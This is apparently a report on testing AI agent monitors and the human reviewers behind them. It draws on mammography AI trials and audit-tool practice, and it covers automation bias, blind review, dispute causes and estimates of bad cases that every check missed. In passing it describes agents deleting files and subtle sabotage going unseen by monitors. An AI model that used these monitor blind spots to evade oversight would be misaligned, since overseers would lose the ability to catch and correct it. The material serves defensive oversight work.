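The result for false alarms is harder to interpret. On 14 healthy cases that the AI had wrongly marked, the readers' specificity rose from 21% without the AI's help to 39% with it, so they recalled fewer healthy women. The researchers suggest that readers may dismiss false marks. However, the tool showed every area that scored at least 10 out of 100, and in one published example its three marks scored between 10 and 35. Low scores may have reassured the readers, in which case they were again deferring to the AI.

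The study used ten readers and a test set full of AI errors, so its exact percentages won't apply to ordinary screening. But the drop on missed cancers is large enough to matter for anyone who shows reviewers a monitor's "no flag" before they read the transcript.

### How people respond to a flag they disagree with

People are often much harder to persuade when a machine raises an alarm than when a person does. In ScreenTrustCAD, a trial with 54,991 women, radiologists discussed mammograms that had been flagged by the AI or by either of two radiologists. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* gives the results by the source of the flag.

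| Who flagged the mammogram | Women recalled after discussion | Recalled women who had cancer |
|---|---|---|
| AI only | 4.6% | 22% |
| One radiologist only | 14.2% | 3.4% |
| Both radiologists, not the AI | 57.2% | 2.5% |
| AI and one radiologist | 38.6% | 25% |
| AI and both radiologists | 82.6% | 34.2% |

For every 1,000 mammograms that only the AI flagged, the radiologists recalled 46 women and found about ten cancers. For every 1,000 that a single radiologist flagged, they recalled 142 women and found about five cancers. They trusted a colleague's flag more than the AI's, although they found about half as many cancers among the mammograms a colleague had flagged.

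The reviewers may have been right to dismiss most of the AI's flags, because the 22% cancer rate applies only to the women they recalled, presumably the clearest cases. Only later follow-up would show how many of the others had cancer.

In the third row, the AI had not flagged the women, but the radiologists recalled more than half of them anyway. At least one person in this trial had already called the mammogram suspicious before the discussion, whereas the readers in the eye-tracking study saw the AI's marks while they were still deciding. That difference in timing could explain why the lack of an AI flag swayed the readers in the eye-tracking study but not the radiologists in this trial, though the studies differ in many other ways.

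Warren and colleagues measured the harm such scepticism can do. They studied 371 cancers that were found only after the original screening, either between appointments or at the next one three years later. Before arbitration, the AI or the first human reader had flagged about 124 of them. After arbitration, only about 31 were still flagged. With two human readers, the numbers were about 51 and 21. Arbitration therefore removed most of the large advantage that the AI's early warnings had provided.

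This also explains why estimates made before arbitration look better. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* estimates that using AI as a second reader would detect 18–20% more cancers, but that figure doesn't account for people overruling the AI.

The arbitrating readers had some good reasons to doubt the AI's flags. Experts had recorded the cancer's location in 84 of the 93 cases that the pairs wrongly dismissed. The AI had marked only the wrong place in 36 of these, and had marked both the cancer and harmless areas in another 20. A reader who examines a marked area and finds nothing there will reasonably dismiss the flag.

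Suppose a monitor flags an AI agent's transcript because of a harmless network request, and the damaging deletion is 200 lines further down. The reviewer will check the request and close the case. The test results would count this as a catch by the monitor and an error by the reviewer. A tester should therefore record both whether the monitor raised a flag and which action triggered it.

### What AI as a second reader did to the workload

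Disagreements take time to settle. In Warren and colleagues' study, the AI affected the two screening centres differently because they had different rules for arbitration.

| | Rule | Arbitration with two people | Arbitration with one person and the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre 1 | Arbitrate only disagreements | 3.9% of women | 9.4% of women |
| Centre 2 | Arbitrate every recall | 11.3% of women | 13.8% of women |

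Overall, the AI still saved time, because it replaced one of the two readings that every mammogram needs. If an arbitration takes five times as long as an ordinary reading, total reading time fell by 36% at the first centre and 44% at the second. Accuracy was about the same, with a sensitivity of 49.2% with the AI and 48.0% without it, and a specificity of 96.8% and 96.5%. (Both sensitivities look low because they count cancers that appeared up to three years later.)

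A company that adds a monitor but keeps all its human checks will have more disputes to settle without saving on human review. It should estimate in advance how many disputes to expect and decide who has time to settle them.

In Sweden, the randomised MASAI trial compared AI-supported reading of mammograms with ordinary double reading. AI support raised detection from 5.0 to 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44%, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. People and AI together can therefore do better than two people, but the trial compared whole systems and doesn't isolate what happened when the AI and the human reader disagreed. *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (Yesil, 2026) reports that a trial of 700,000 women at 30 UK sites is now testing AI in place of the second reader.

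### Auditors who discount the machine

Financial auditors face a similar choice when their firm's evidence contradicts a client's estimate. *Man Versus Machine* (Commerford, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) found that auditors proposed smaller corrections to the estimate when the evidence came from an AI system than when it came from a human specialist.

An earlier version of the paper, *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*, describes the experiment in detail. In an invented case, 170 auditors with about four years' experience reviewed how much a bank had set aside for bad loans. Their firm's evidence suggested that the bank had overstated its earnings by $28 million. All the auditors saw the same evidence, but some read that it came from the firm's valuation specialists and others that it came from the firm's AI system. The bank's own method also varied. Some auditors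 read that it applied detailed market data uniformly, and others that it relied on its loan officers' judgement.

| How the bank made its estimate | Average correction, evidence from specialists | Average correction, evidence from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform method with market data | $19.8 million | $11.2 million |
| Judgement of loan officers | $22.1 million | $19.9 million |

Whether the source was the AI or the specialists made a clear difference only when the bank's method looked systematic. Yet the auditors thought their firm saw the two as about equally credible (5.6 out of 7 for the AI and 5.9 for the specialists). The bank could bias the estimate with either method, and in the systematic version it had left out the least favourable of three price indices.

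The evidence for this pattern is moderate. The researchers excluded 29 people who misremembered key facts of the case, and the combined effect of source and method was not statistically significant when those people were included. Only 4% of participants had used AI in an audit, so auditors may respond differently now.

AI agents usually explain their actions in an orderly way, much like the bank with its market data. If reviewers respond as these auditors did, they will be most likely to dismiss a monitor's flag when the agent's explanation looks methodical, whether or not it is true. A company could test this by giving reviewers the same bad transcripts with and without the agent's explanation.

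Later experiments suggest that the details of the machine also affect how much people rely on it. Ulla and Commerford, in *Reliance on Algorithmic Estimates*, studied whether auditors rely more on algorithms that learn. Gies College of Business (2025) reports that how a firm describes this ability affects how much its staff trust the system. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, found that a good but imperfect record increased people's reliance on an algorithm less than it increased their reliance on a human adviser, especially for decisions about financial reporting.

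### Whether deference or distrust is the bigger problem

People can rely on an AI too much or too little. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found over-reliance or related biases in ten of them. It also found studies in which clinicians dismissed alerts or lost trust sharply after seeing the AI make a mistake.

Whether people can check an AI's answer themselves seems to be an important factor in how much they rely on it. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a small study mostly of nurses, contrasts its results with an experiment in which 223 dermatologists judged images in their own specialty and relied little on the AI. In the smaller study, participants accepted half of the incorrect recommendations, even though they reported trusting them less than the correct ones. Asking reviewers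 how much they trust a monitor is therefore a poor substitute for observing what they do.

It can also be hard to tell distrust from good judgement. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, had four radiologists review first readings by either an AI or a colleague. When the first reading was wrong, the odds that they corrected it were about twice as high if it came from the AI. Distrust of AI may not explain the difference, because for half of the cases the radiologists did not know whether the AI or a colleague had made the first reading. Some of the AI's mistakes may have been easier to recognise. The radiologists corrected 63% of its false alarms about large, benign calcium deposits but only 21% of those about benign masses.

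The radiologists also corrected more cases when they knew whether a person or an AI had read the mammogram first (19.1%, compared with 13.6% when they did not know). But they dismissed 13 cancers that the AI had marked correctly.

On this evidence, deferring to the monitor is the greater risk when it raises no flag, or when the reviewer lacks the time or knowledge to check its verdict. Distrusting it is the greater risk when a flag contradicts something the reviewer already believes, or when most flags are false. Reviewers of AI agents are likely to face both risks, because they may never open a transcript that the monitor passed, and they learn from experience that most flags are false. If 6.5% of flags are real, as in the earlier example with a threshold of 7, a reviewer who dismisses every flag unread will be right 93.5% of the time.

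A reviewer's overall accuracy is nearly useless as a check. GovAI recommends that companies publish the share of synthetic attacks that reviewers escalate, counting only the attacks that reach human review. This would show how many correct flags reviewers dismiss, and a reviewer who dismissed everything would score zero.

### Recording the human verdict first

The simplest protection against deference is for reviewers to write down their verdict before they see the monitor's. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* reports this result from a randomised experiment with trainee teachers. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive* recommends that radiologists read the image unaided and document their impression before the AI's result appears. In *AI software as a third reader in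 breast cancer screening*, two radiologists read each mammogram without the AI's result and saw it only if the case went to a consensus meeting.

A reviewer who receives only flagged transcripts already knows the monitor's verdict, which makes it harder to judge them independently. The company therefore has to mix in some transcripts that the monitor passed. If 15 of the 50 transcripts a reviewer reads each week are unflagged, the reviewer can no longer assume that something is wrong with each one. The display also has to hide the monitor's score and explanation.

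Hiding the monitor's explanation slows reviewers down, since a flag that points to one command in a long transcript saves a lot of reading. A sensible compromise is to ask for a verdict first, then show the explanation and let the reviewer change the verdict. The company keeps both verdicts. In urgent cases, such as when an agent is still deleting files, someone should stop the agent before the blind review. A company that can't blind-review every flag can do so for a random sample.

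### Sending disputes to a third reviewer

A third reviewer then judges every disputed case without seeing either verdict. The company should mix in some cases on which the monitor and the first reviewer agreed, because a reviewer who received only disputes could infer that somebody had called each case bad. Including agreed cases is also the only way to find mistakes that both the monitor and the first reviewer made.

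Warren and colleagues could not hide the earlier verdicts from the pairs. The AI's marks were on the images and the human reader's decision was on the paperwork, as they would be in a real clinic. The researchers acknowledge that this may have biased the results. It also makes it hard to tell how many of the 93 dismissed cancers the pairs would have recognised if they had not known which opinion came from the machine.

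Suppose a reviewer has read 1,000 transcripts from a company's riskiest agents without seeing the monitor's verdicts. Another reviewer then reads every transcript on which the monitor and the first reviewer disagree, along with a random sample of the rest.

| Verdicts | Cases | Read by third reviewer | Third reviewer says bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both say bad | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| Only the monitor flags it | 50 | 50 | 12 |
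| Only the reviewer says bad | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Neither says bad | 910 | 91 | 1 |

The first three rows contain 30 + 12 + 8 = 50 bad cases. The monitor flagged 42 of them, so its recall would be 84% if there were no others. But the third reviewer also found one bad case among 91 that both the monitor and the human reviewer had passed, which suggests about ten in the full 910. That raises the total to about 60 bad cases and lowers the monitor's recall to about 70%.

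The estimate of ten depends on a single case, and the 95% interval runs from almost none to more than 50. The company should read more of that group before it publishes a figure. Without the sample, though, it would have assumed the number was zero.

### Finding the cause of each dispute

To decide what to repair, the company needs to know why the monitor and the human reviewer disagreed, as well as who was right. The third reviewer, who can now see both verdicts and the reasons for them, should assign each dispute to one of four causes.

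| Cause | How to recognise it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear rule | Other experts also split on the case | Rewrite the labelling rule and relabel the cases that it affects |
| Missing context | A verdict changes once the monitor or reviewer gets the missing information | Add that information to what they see |
| Monitor error | The rule is clear and the monitor had the information, but its verdict was wrong | Change its prompt, model or threshold, then retest it |
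| Reviewer error | The reviewer reaches the right verdict on seeing the case again, unprompted, some weeks later | Shorten the queue, train the reviewer, or add a second reader for serious cases |

When the agent deleted a folder of test results, the engineer may have approved the deletion in a chat that the monitor does not read. If so, the disagreement comes from missing context, and a better model would make the same mistake. The tester can confirm this by adding the approval to the transcript and running the monitor again. If the engineer wrote only "clean up the old stuff", experts may disagree about whether that covers the folder, and the rule needs another sentence.

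Extra context can mislead people too. The AI that Warren and colleagues tested did not analyse women's earlier mammograms, but the arbitrating readers could see them. Earlier images were available for 75% of the 93 cancers that the readers wrongly dismissed, compared with 51% of all arbitrated cases in the AI group. The researchers suggest that some readers may have overruled the AI because they saw no change since the previous image.

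Counting the causes of disagreements helps a company decide where to spend money. If 35 of 60 disagreements arise because the monitor can't see approvals, connecting it to the chat system where they are given will probably help more than buying a new model. Some fixes should be made outside the monitor's prompt. If a company makes the monitor less sensitive every time a reviewer wrongly dismisses an alert, the monitor will miss the same problems the reviewers do.

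### Keeping the original verdicts

Once a dispute is settled, the company should keep the original verdicts and record the final one beside them, along with the cause of the disagreement and the versions of the monitor and rule in use at the time. If it overwrites the losing verdict, the monitor and the reviewers will appear to have agreed all along, any agreement statistic will be meaningless, and nobody will be able to report accurately how many disputes there were.

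The reviewers' original verdicts also show how the monitor affects their judgment. Suppose that reviewers changed 30 verdicts after seeing the monitor's explanation, and that the third reviewer agreed with 18 of the changes. The reviewers then corrected 18 mistakes and abandoned 12 right answers. If most of those 12 answers were about bad cases that the monitor had passed, the company should stop telling reviewers when the monitor has found nothing.

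A controlled test shows more clearly how much reviewers defer to the monitor. The tester shows reviewers stored transcripts whose correct verdicts are known. Each transcript goes to one group with a flag, to another marked as passed, and to a third with no verdict from the monitor. If the reviewers catch 70% of bad cases with no verdict and 45% when the monitor appears to have passed them, deference lowers their catch rate by 25 percentage points. If they catch no more with a flag than without one, they are ignoring the monitor. The reviewers should know that some verdicts in the exercise are artificial, and none of their decisions should affect live agents.

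### Estimating what both of them missed

Two independent searches for bad cases can also give a rough estimate of how many both missed. Suppose the monitor finds 40 cases that later turn out to be bad, people who have not seen its flags find 25, and 20 cases are on both lists.

The 25 human finds serve as a test of the monitor. It caught 20 of them, or 80%. If it also caught 80% of all the bad cases, its 40 finds are 80% of the total:

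estimated total = 40 × 25 ÷ 20 = 50

Together, the monitor and the people found 40 + 25 − 20 = 45 different cases out of an estimated 50, so about five remain unfound. Chance alone makes this estimate uncertain. The monitor found 20 of the 25 cases that people found, and the 95% interval for that share runs from about 59% to 93%, so the total could be as high as 67 and the number unfound as high as 22.

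The larger problem is that the calculation assumes the two searches are independent. If some cases are obvious, the monitor and the people will both find them, the lists will overlap more than they should, and the estimated total will be too low. The following case produces exactly the same counts:

| | Bad cases | Monitor finds | People find | Both find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 20 | 20 | 19 | 19 |
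| Subtle | 120 | 20 | 6 | 1 |
| **Total** | **140** | **40** | **25** | **20** |

There are 140 bad cases, and 95 of them are still unfound, not five. The monitor's recall is 29% rather than 80%. The company could not tell this from the two combined lists.

Calculating the total separately for obvious and subtle cases would fix this example, since 20 × 6 ÷ 1 gives the correct 120. But that figure depends on a single shared case, and someone has to decide which cases are subtle without knowing who found them. The estimate will instead be far too high if the monitor reads mostly coding sessions and people report mostly problems with email, because the lists will hardly overlap.

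Breast screening shows how much two searches can both miss. In Warren and colleagues' data, the original screening had found 352 cancers, and another 371 came to light later. Many of the later ones may have been invisible or not yet present at the time of screening, so they weren't all errors. About 320 of the 371 were on neither original reader's list, so comparing the lists could not have revealed them. For a company, the equivalent of medical follow-up is waiting for damage to appear, but subtle sabotage may never cause visible damage.

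The overlap estimate is therefore best treated as a minimum when the two searches cover the same traffic and tend to find the same kind of case. An estimate of 30 missing bad cases means the company has a problem, but even if the estimate is zero, the company still has to read a random sample of what the monitor passed.

### OpenAI's comparison with employee reports

OpenAI made an overlap comparison of this kind when it said that its monitor had flagged every transcript that employees flagged independently. GovAI objects that the employees may have flagged mostly obvious cases. When the monitor finds everything on the employees' list, the estimated total always equals the monitor's own count, which implies that the monitor missed nothing, however many subtle cases there are. For example, if the monitor has 40 confirmed cases, including all ten that employees reported, the estimated total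 is 40 × 10 ÷ 10 = 40.

Suppose there are 100 bad cases, of which 20 are obvious. The monitor finds all 20 obvious cases and 20 of the other 80. Employees report half of the obvious cases and none of the others. OpenAI could then truthfully say that its monitor had flagged everything employees reported, although it had missed 60% of the bad cases.

The comparison still has some value. If the monitor had failed to flag a report that turned out to be right, that would have proved a miss, and a monitor that can't catch what employees notice in passing is a poor one. The test is more demanding when there are more reports. With ten reports, all flagged, the true miss rate for cases of that kind could still be as high as 26%.

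OpenAI could make the figure more informative by also publishing the share of the monitor's confirmed cases that employees had reported on their own. In the example, employees reported ten of the monitor's 40. A share that low would suggest that employees miss most bad cases and that their reports are therefore a weak test of the monitor. The company could also pay a few people to search a random set of transcripts thoroughly, without seeing any flags, and compare the monitor's findings with theirs instead of with reports from employees who happened to notice something while doing other work.

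## How auditors use and test automated tools

Financial auditors had to learn to test other people's software when their clients moved their accounts onto computers. Later they began to search those accounts with their own software, which they also had to test. An AI monitor resembles both kinds of software, because a company relies on it as a control and it searches a large volume of records for the few that matter.

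### From printed ledgers to continuous auditing

At first, many auditors worked around the computer by taking a few invoices, calculating by hand what the accounts should show, and comparing this with the printout. That tells an auditor little about a program that processes a million invoices under rules that apply to only some of them. Computer-assisted auditing replaced this method. Auditors ran their own software on copies of the client's files to add up totals, find duplicates and pick samples, and they began testing the client's programs directly.

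Most of these checks took place once a year. Continuous auditing, which researchers began to propose in the late 1980s, repeats them every day or as each transaction occurs. It can also cover data outside the accounts. The IIA's *GTAG 3 Continuous Auditing*, a guide from the professional body for internal auditors (employees who check their own company's controls), lists security settings, incident records and changes to computer configurations among the data to search for outliers.

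### Four ways to test a program

A company might use a program to pay its suppliers. The program pays an invoice if the invoice matches an order and a delivery, but it holds any invoice above $10,000 until a second manager approves it. Auditors have four standard ways of testing such a program.

To use test data, the auditor makes up invoices, works out how the program should treat each one, and runs them through a copy of the program. One invoice might be for $9,999, another for $10,001, and another might come from a supplier that doesn't exist. If invoices over $10,000 need a second approval and the program pays the $10,001 invoice without one, its logic is wrong. Correct results apply only to the copy, though. The company may be running a different version, or clerks may be able to pay invoices without using the program. The auditor also can't test everything, since a program that checks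 20 yes-or-no conditions has over a million possible combinations.

An integrated test facility puts the invented cases into the live system. The auditor sets up a fictitious supplier and submits invoices in its name, and the company's staff and software process them along with the real ones. This tests the version of the program that the company uses, as well as whether invoices reach the program and whether managers look at what they approve. However, it also puts invented entries in the company's real accounts. Somebody has to remove them before the company reports its results, and make sure that the fictitious supplier isn't paid. Staff who learn the supplier's name may also start handling its invoices with special care.

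In parallel simulation, the auditor writes a second program from the company's stated rules, runs last quarter's real invoices through it and compares the results with those of the company's program. If the two programs disagree on 60 of 40,000 invoices, the auditor investigates those 60. Perhaps 45 come from a rounding rule that the auditor forgot. The other 15 might be foreign invoices that the company's program compared with a $10,000 limit before converting the currency. Real invoices include combinations that nobody would have thought to invent as test cases. But the method can't show whether the invoices are genuine, because both programs use the same data. It also can't detect an error if the auditor and the company's programmer misread a rule in the same way, because the results will agree.

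An embedded audit module is the auditor's code running inside the company's system. It copies every transaction that meets certain criteria, such as a payment to a supplier whose bank details changed that week, to a file that the auditor reads. It checks transactions as they happen, so it can catch an override that somebody reverses before the end of the year. But it reports nothing outside its criteria, and the people whose transactions it checks may also control the system it runs on.

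### The AT&T system

AT&T Bell Laboratories built one of the early continuous auditing systems for the company's internal auditors. *The Continuous Audit of Online Systems* (Vasarhelyi and Halper, first published in 1991) describes it as a way to audit large, paperless systems that run in real time. *The CPAS / CCM experiences* (Vasarhelyi, 1996) gives a fuller account.

The designers wanted to eventually put audit modules inside AT&T's financial systems, but modules can slow a system down, and Vasarhelyi advises installing them only when the system is due for a major change anyway. The team began with a simpler method, adding an instruction that sent the auditors' workstation a copy of each regular report the systems already printed for managers. Software on the workstation extracted the figures and checked them against each other and against expected values.

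Some of the checks were simple bookkeeping. In a billing system, the amount billed should equal the value of the invoices received, minus those that failed checks, minus any increase in the value of invoices held back (or plus any decrease). If $5.0 million comes in, $0.2 million fails and the amount held back grows by $0.3 million, the company should bill $4.5 million. If it bills $4.2 million, $0.3 million is unaccounted for.

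Other checks used typical ratios. Vasarhelyi works through an invented system that bills long-distance calls, which arrive on magnetic tapes. On average, 2.3 tapes make up one dataset, a dataset holds 130,000 calls, a call costs $0.71, and a 25% discount applies to 47% of the calls. Each tape should therefore produce bills of about:

130,000 ÷ 2.3 × $0.71 × (1 − 0.25 × 0.47) = $35,415

This check can detect smaller shortfalls when the ratios are more stable. If the number of tapes per dataset normally varies between 1.8 and 2.8, the expected amount per tape ranges from about $29,000 to $45,000, so the company could lose 15% of its billing on an average day without triggering an alarm. Vasarhelyi suggests dividing the tapes by supplier. In his example, one group of telephone companies averages 0.7 tapes per dataset and another averages 2.7. Setting a separate standard for each group would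 allow a narrower range.

Who received an alarm depended on how serious it was. Minor alarms concerned the auditing system itself, and low-level ones went to operating managers. More serious ones went to an auditor, and the most serious also went to top management.

AT&T tried the prototype on two very large financial systems. The main difficulty was finding out what the rules should be. The knowledge was scattered across manuals, system charts, managers and auditors, and the team couldn't tell in advance whether a given area had an expert. Novice auditors at first wanted to see only how the system looked on a single day. Once they saw the trends, they started asking for more checks.

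Vasarhelyi also admits there was "very little validation" of the rules the team built into the system. The programmers had translated the rules from algebra into database queries that looked nothing like the originals, which made them harder to check. Almost thirty years later, participants in NIST's workshops made much the same complaint about AI monitoring tools.

He argues that a program still needs checking after it has passed its tests. Even if nobody has changed the program for years, somebody may have changed another system that supplies its data, or automated a manual check that used to come before it. That is a good reason to monitor a program's inputs, as a drift detector does.

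### Siemens and the flood of alarms

*Continuous Monitoring of Business Process Controls* (Alles, Brennan and colleagues, 2006) describes a later pilot in the internal IT audit department of Siemens. The pilot used a separate system that could read data from the company's business software but not change it. This avoids one weakness of embedded modules, which is that their audit code sits inside the system it checks.

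The pilot's most useful finding for anyone running an AI monitor is that preventing "alarm floods" is critical, as Alles and colleagues concluded. A later paper, *How active learning and process mining can act as Continuous Auditing catalyst*, says that these floods, which consist mostly of false positives, can incapacitate an internal audit department. For example, if a company makes two million ledger entries a year and its rules flag 1% of them, auditors have to clear 20,000 exceptions. At ten minutes each, that takes about 3,300 hours, or nearly two full-time jobs.

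The Siemens team dealt with this by arranging alarms in a hierarchy and sending each one to a person with the appropriate role, much as AT&T had done. Routing shortens the auditors' queue, but somebody still has to clear every false alarm. An alarm can also go to the manager whose department caused it, and that manager has a reason to close it quickly. Auditors therefore need to sample the alarms that managers have closed. Other researchers have tried to reduce the number of alarms by combining the evidence behind several of them before anyone reviews them.

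### What a test of every transaction can miss

Software lets auditors test every transaction in a file instead of a sample, but the test doesn't cover transactions missing from the file. If a company never recorded an invoice, a test of all its recorded invoices won't find it.

The FRC's *AI in audit* (2025) describes an invented firm that uses AI to look for fraudulent journals, which are entries in a company's ledger. Before using the tool, the audit team has to establish that the ledger data is complete and accurate and that each entry includes fields such as the date, the time and the person who posted it. Auditors can check part of this by adding up the entries and seeing whether they explain the change in each account balance. This catches a missing page of the ledger but not a debt that the company left out of both the entries and the balance. An earlier FRC review, *The use of Technology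 in the audit of financial statements* (2020), says that auditors depend on management being able and willing to supply detailed data.

Rules also find only what they describe. If managers need approval for purchases above $1,000, a rule that looks for larger purchases won't catch a manager who splits one into several small ones, a trick Vasarhelyi mentions. Somebody can add a rule for split purchases, but only after thinking of it. Vasarhelyi also points out that automating clerical work can remove the supervisor who might have noticed something odd.

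The invented firm tries to fill this gap with a model that flags journal entries that are unusual for the company. The model may miss a mistake that staff make all the time, because if they always post a certain cost to the wrong account, that account looks normal. The firm therefore also runs fixed rules and combines both sets of results into a single score. An entry that breaks one rule but otherwise looks ordinary may score below the threshold for follow-up.

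In one case in the FRC example, the model flags some journals because their values are unusual for entries with that description at that time of day. The auditors find that the values are correct, but that somebody has wrongly described the unflagged journals with the same description. The transactions are genuine, so there is no fraud, but an auditor who closed the flags as false alarms would have missed the error. The same could happen with an AI monitor that learns what is normal from agents that are already misbehaving.

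The FRC warns in its 2026 guidance that AI-based tests of whole populations may be less conclusive about individual items than traditional audit work. For example, software can match 50,000 sales invoices to payments in a few minutes. A match is good evidence that the customer paid, but the company may have recorded the sale in the wrong year. An auditor who reads the contracts and delivery notes for 60 of those sales can check the year too. But even if all 60 are right, up to 4.9% of the 50,000 sales (about 2,400) could still be wrong, at 95% confidence.

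The FRC says it may be impossible to compare the strength of the two kinds of evidence numerically, and leaves the comparison to professional judgement. It doesn't require the new test to be as persuasive as the old one, as long as the firm doesn't overstate what the new test shows and the audit as a whole meets the standards. A company could do both tests, since they have different weaknesses.

### What the FRC found at six audit firms

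Audit firms have to check their own tools as well as their clients' software. The FRC's *Certification of Automated Tools and Techniques* (June 2025) describes how the six largest UK firms (BDO, Deloitte, EY, Forvis Mazars, KPMG and PwC) do this. "Automated tools and techniques" is the FRC's term for software that auditors use to assess risk or gather evidence. The FRC requested documents from the firms in April 2024 and met them that summer. It studied their processes, using a small sample of tools as illustrations, and did not measure the tools' accuracy.

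All six firms had a process for certifying tools before audit teams used them. Testers compared a tool's output with the output they expected, for example, or read its code. There were some gaps, however:

- At some firms, certain tools that were already in use when the formal process began had never gone through it. The firms said that they had tested these tools at the time, though with less formal records.
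- Some firms exempted tools that only a few teams used, and left those teams to check the tools themselves.
- Some of the forms for these checks read as if filling them in was optional.

Only two firms stated a tool's limitations in the certification templates. Others said they covered limitations in training and guidance where relevant. That may be enough for the people who use the tool, but whoever approves it should also see what it can't do.

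None of the firms formally measured whether its tools improved audits. They mostly counted how many teams used the more popular ones, typically to manage licences. The FRC understood that the firms wanted to develop this area, and that the effect of a tool sometimes came up when they investigated why an audit had gone wrong. The firms have a reasonable defence, because the effect is hard to quantify, as the FRC acknowledged in 2020. Nobody carries out the same audit both with and without a tool, and when a tool finds nothing, it may be because the audit had no problems for it to detect.

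Counting a tool's users doesn't measure its recall. A firm could better test a new tool by running it on the records from past audits in which somebody later discovered a misstatement, and checking whether it flags the entries responsible. This would measure recall only on the kinds of misstatement that eventually came to light.

The 2020 review shows that wide use of a tool is weak evidence that it improves audits. By then, three firms were encouraging, and even mandating, data analytics in the audit of revenue. The FRC had not seen this lead auditors to find and correct significant errors, although they understood their clients' revenue much better. On a few audits, teams had used a tool that didn't suit the company, which the FRC considered almost inevitable when firms push hard to deploy a tool. Overall audit quality had not risen enough either. In the 2018/19 inspections, only 75% of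 the audits of large listed companies were good or needed only limited improvements.

This does not prove that the tools failed, because most of the problems that inspectors found with revenue involved complex cases in which analytics was not the main procedure. But every usage figure could have gone up without anyone learning whether the tools worked. Similarly, a company can report how many of its agents have a monitor without knowing whether the monitors work.

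Most firms recertified a tool only when it changed, and they usually relied on the tool's owner to notice. Two firms asked owners to confirm every year whether the tool had changed significantly. One firm required recertification at least every three years, which the FRC praised as a backstop for tools that seldom change. Three years is far too long for a monitor that runs on a hosted language model, which the provider may replace several times in that period, though it may be reasonable for a program that sorts ledger entries by fixed rules.

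The firms acknowledged that their existing processes might not cover the additional risks of AI and were planning changes. The FRC urged them to act as soon as possible, because auditors were already using some of the tools. At that time, the firms used generative AI only for tasks such as answering staff questions, not for gathering audit evidence.

### The 2026 guidance on generative and agentic AI

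In March 2026, the FRC published guidance for the technical teams that develop generative and agentic AI tools at audit firms. It covers three categories of risk to audit quality:

- **Deficient output.** The tool gets something wrong. For example, its summary of a company's board minutes omits a lawsuit.
- **Misuse of output.** The tool is right, but the auditor misunderstands what its output means. In one of the FRC's examples, a tool finds the leases in a set of contracts, and the auditor takes this for a full summary and misses the company's other obligations.
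- **Non-compliant methodology.** The auditor uses the tool exactly as the firm intended, but the firm's approach doesn't meet auditing standards.

Testing the tool mainly addresses the first of these. Similarly, an accurate AI monitor can still mislead a manager who thinks that no flags means no misbehaviour.

Errors can also arise between the parts of a system, even when each part works correctly. The FRC gives the example of an agent that repeatedly compresses its instructions to fit its limited memory, until they no longer match what the user wanted. Similarly, a tool that summarises flagged transcripts in a monitoring pipeline could leave out the one command that mattered. Such errors are a reason to test the whole pipeline as well as its parts, as the guidance recommends.

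The FRC's guidance allows one model to review another's work. Based on that review, the system can accept the output, reject it, try again or pass it to a person. The FRC also recommends using fixed rules alongside the models, such as requiring every statement to cite its source. A program can check that a citation exists and give the same answer every time, but a person or another model has to judge whether the source supports the statement.

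Firms certify a tool for a particular use, so a firm that has certified one for summarising board minutes can't assume it is fit for reviewing contracts. Firms can define a use broadly and certify tools less often, but then each certification takes more work. A certificate for "monitoring agents" would likewise have to cover everything from coding to customer refunds.

Firms usually can't examine a language model's training data, so testing the outputs matters more than it does for some other software. The FRC suggests testing ordinary cases, edge cases, a wide variety of other cases, and cases chosen to expose known weaknesses such as overconfidence. If auditors write their own prompts, the firm can't evaluate those prompts in advance, so central testing gives less assurance and people may need to review the output more thoroughly.

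The accuracy a tool needs also depends on how people use its output. In one of the FRC's invented examples, a tool summarises board minutes, but the auditor has to read the minutes as well, so the firm can tolerate more mistakes. In another, a tool scores contracts by the risk that the company has recorded the revenue wrongly. Auditors test every contract that scores above a threshold, but nobody checks the individual scores.

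The FRC argues that in this second case, the tool's performance in testing is a good proxy for its performance in use. That holds only if the client's contracts resemble the ones in the test. The invented firm tells auditors who are testing the high-scoring contracts to watch for signs that the tool has ranked others wrongly. But contracts that wrongly score low may have little in common with those that score high. Reading a random sample of the low-scoring contracts, as lawyers do in an elusion test, would be more informative.

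Under the guidance, a firm may accept a higher risk of errors from an AI tool if the audit as a whole becomes less likely to miss a material misstatement than it would with the alternatives. Anthropic similarly compares its blocking monitor with a user who clicks through approval prompts. Both conclusions depend on the alternative being realistic.

People remain involved throughout, and reviewers need enough expertise to recognise an error. They should also know about automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine, and may have to form their own view before comparing it with the tool's. The 2020 review is more explicit about who is accountable. The "responsible individual", who leads the audit and signs the report, is ultimately responsible even if a firm's central team has written the guidance on a tool. The auditor can't pass that responsibility to the tool or to the team that certified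 it.

### US rules on technology-assisted analysis

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of companies listed in the United States. In June 2024, it amended its standards on audit evidence and on responding to risk so that they cover "technology-assisted analysis", in which auditors use software to analyse electronic information. The amendments apply to fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, which means 2026 is the first year covered for companies that report by calendar year. Inspectors therefore have very few completed audits under the new rules to examine so far.

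Among other changes, the PCAOB put more emphasis on controls over information technology, clarified what counts as a "test of details", and stressed that auditors need information at a suitable level of detail. For example, a company's total sales for the year can look right even though it recorded $2 million too much in March and $2 million too little in April. The SEC, the US securities regulator, received six comment letters on the proposal, and the commenters generally supported the effort to modernise the rules.

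*Chair Williams Statement on Adoption of Amendments to Clarify Auditor Responsibilities* names three risks that the PCAOB wanted to reduce. Auditors might miss a misstatement because they didn't investigate items their software had identified. They might rely on third-party electronic information supplied through the company without evaluating it properly. They might also avoid useful software because they weren't sure the standards allowed it.

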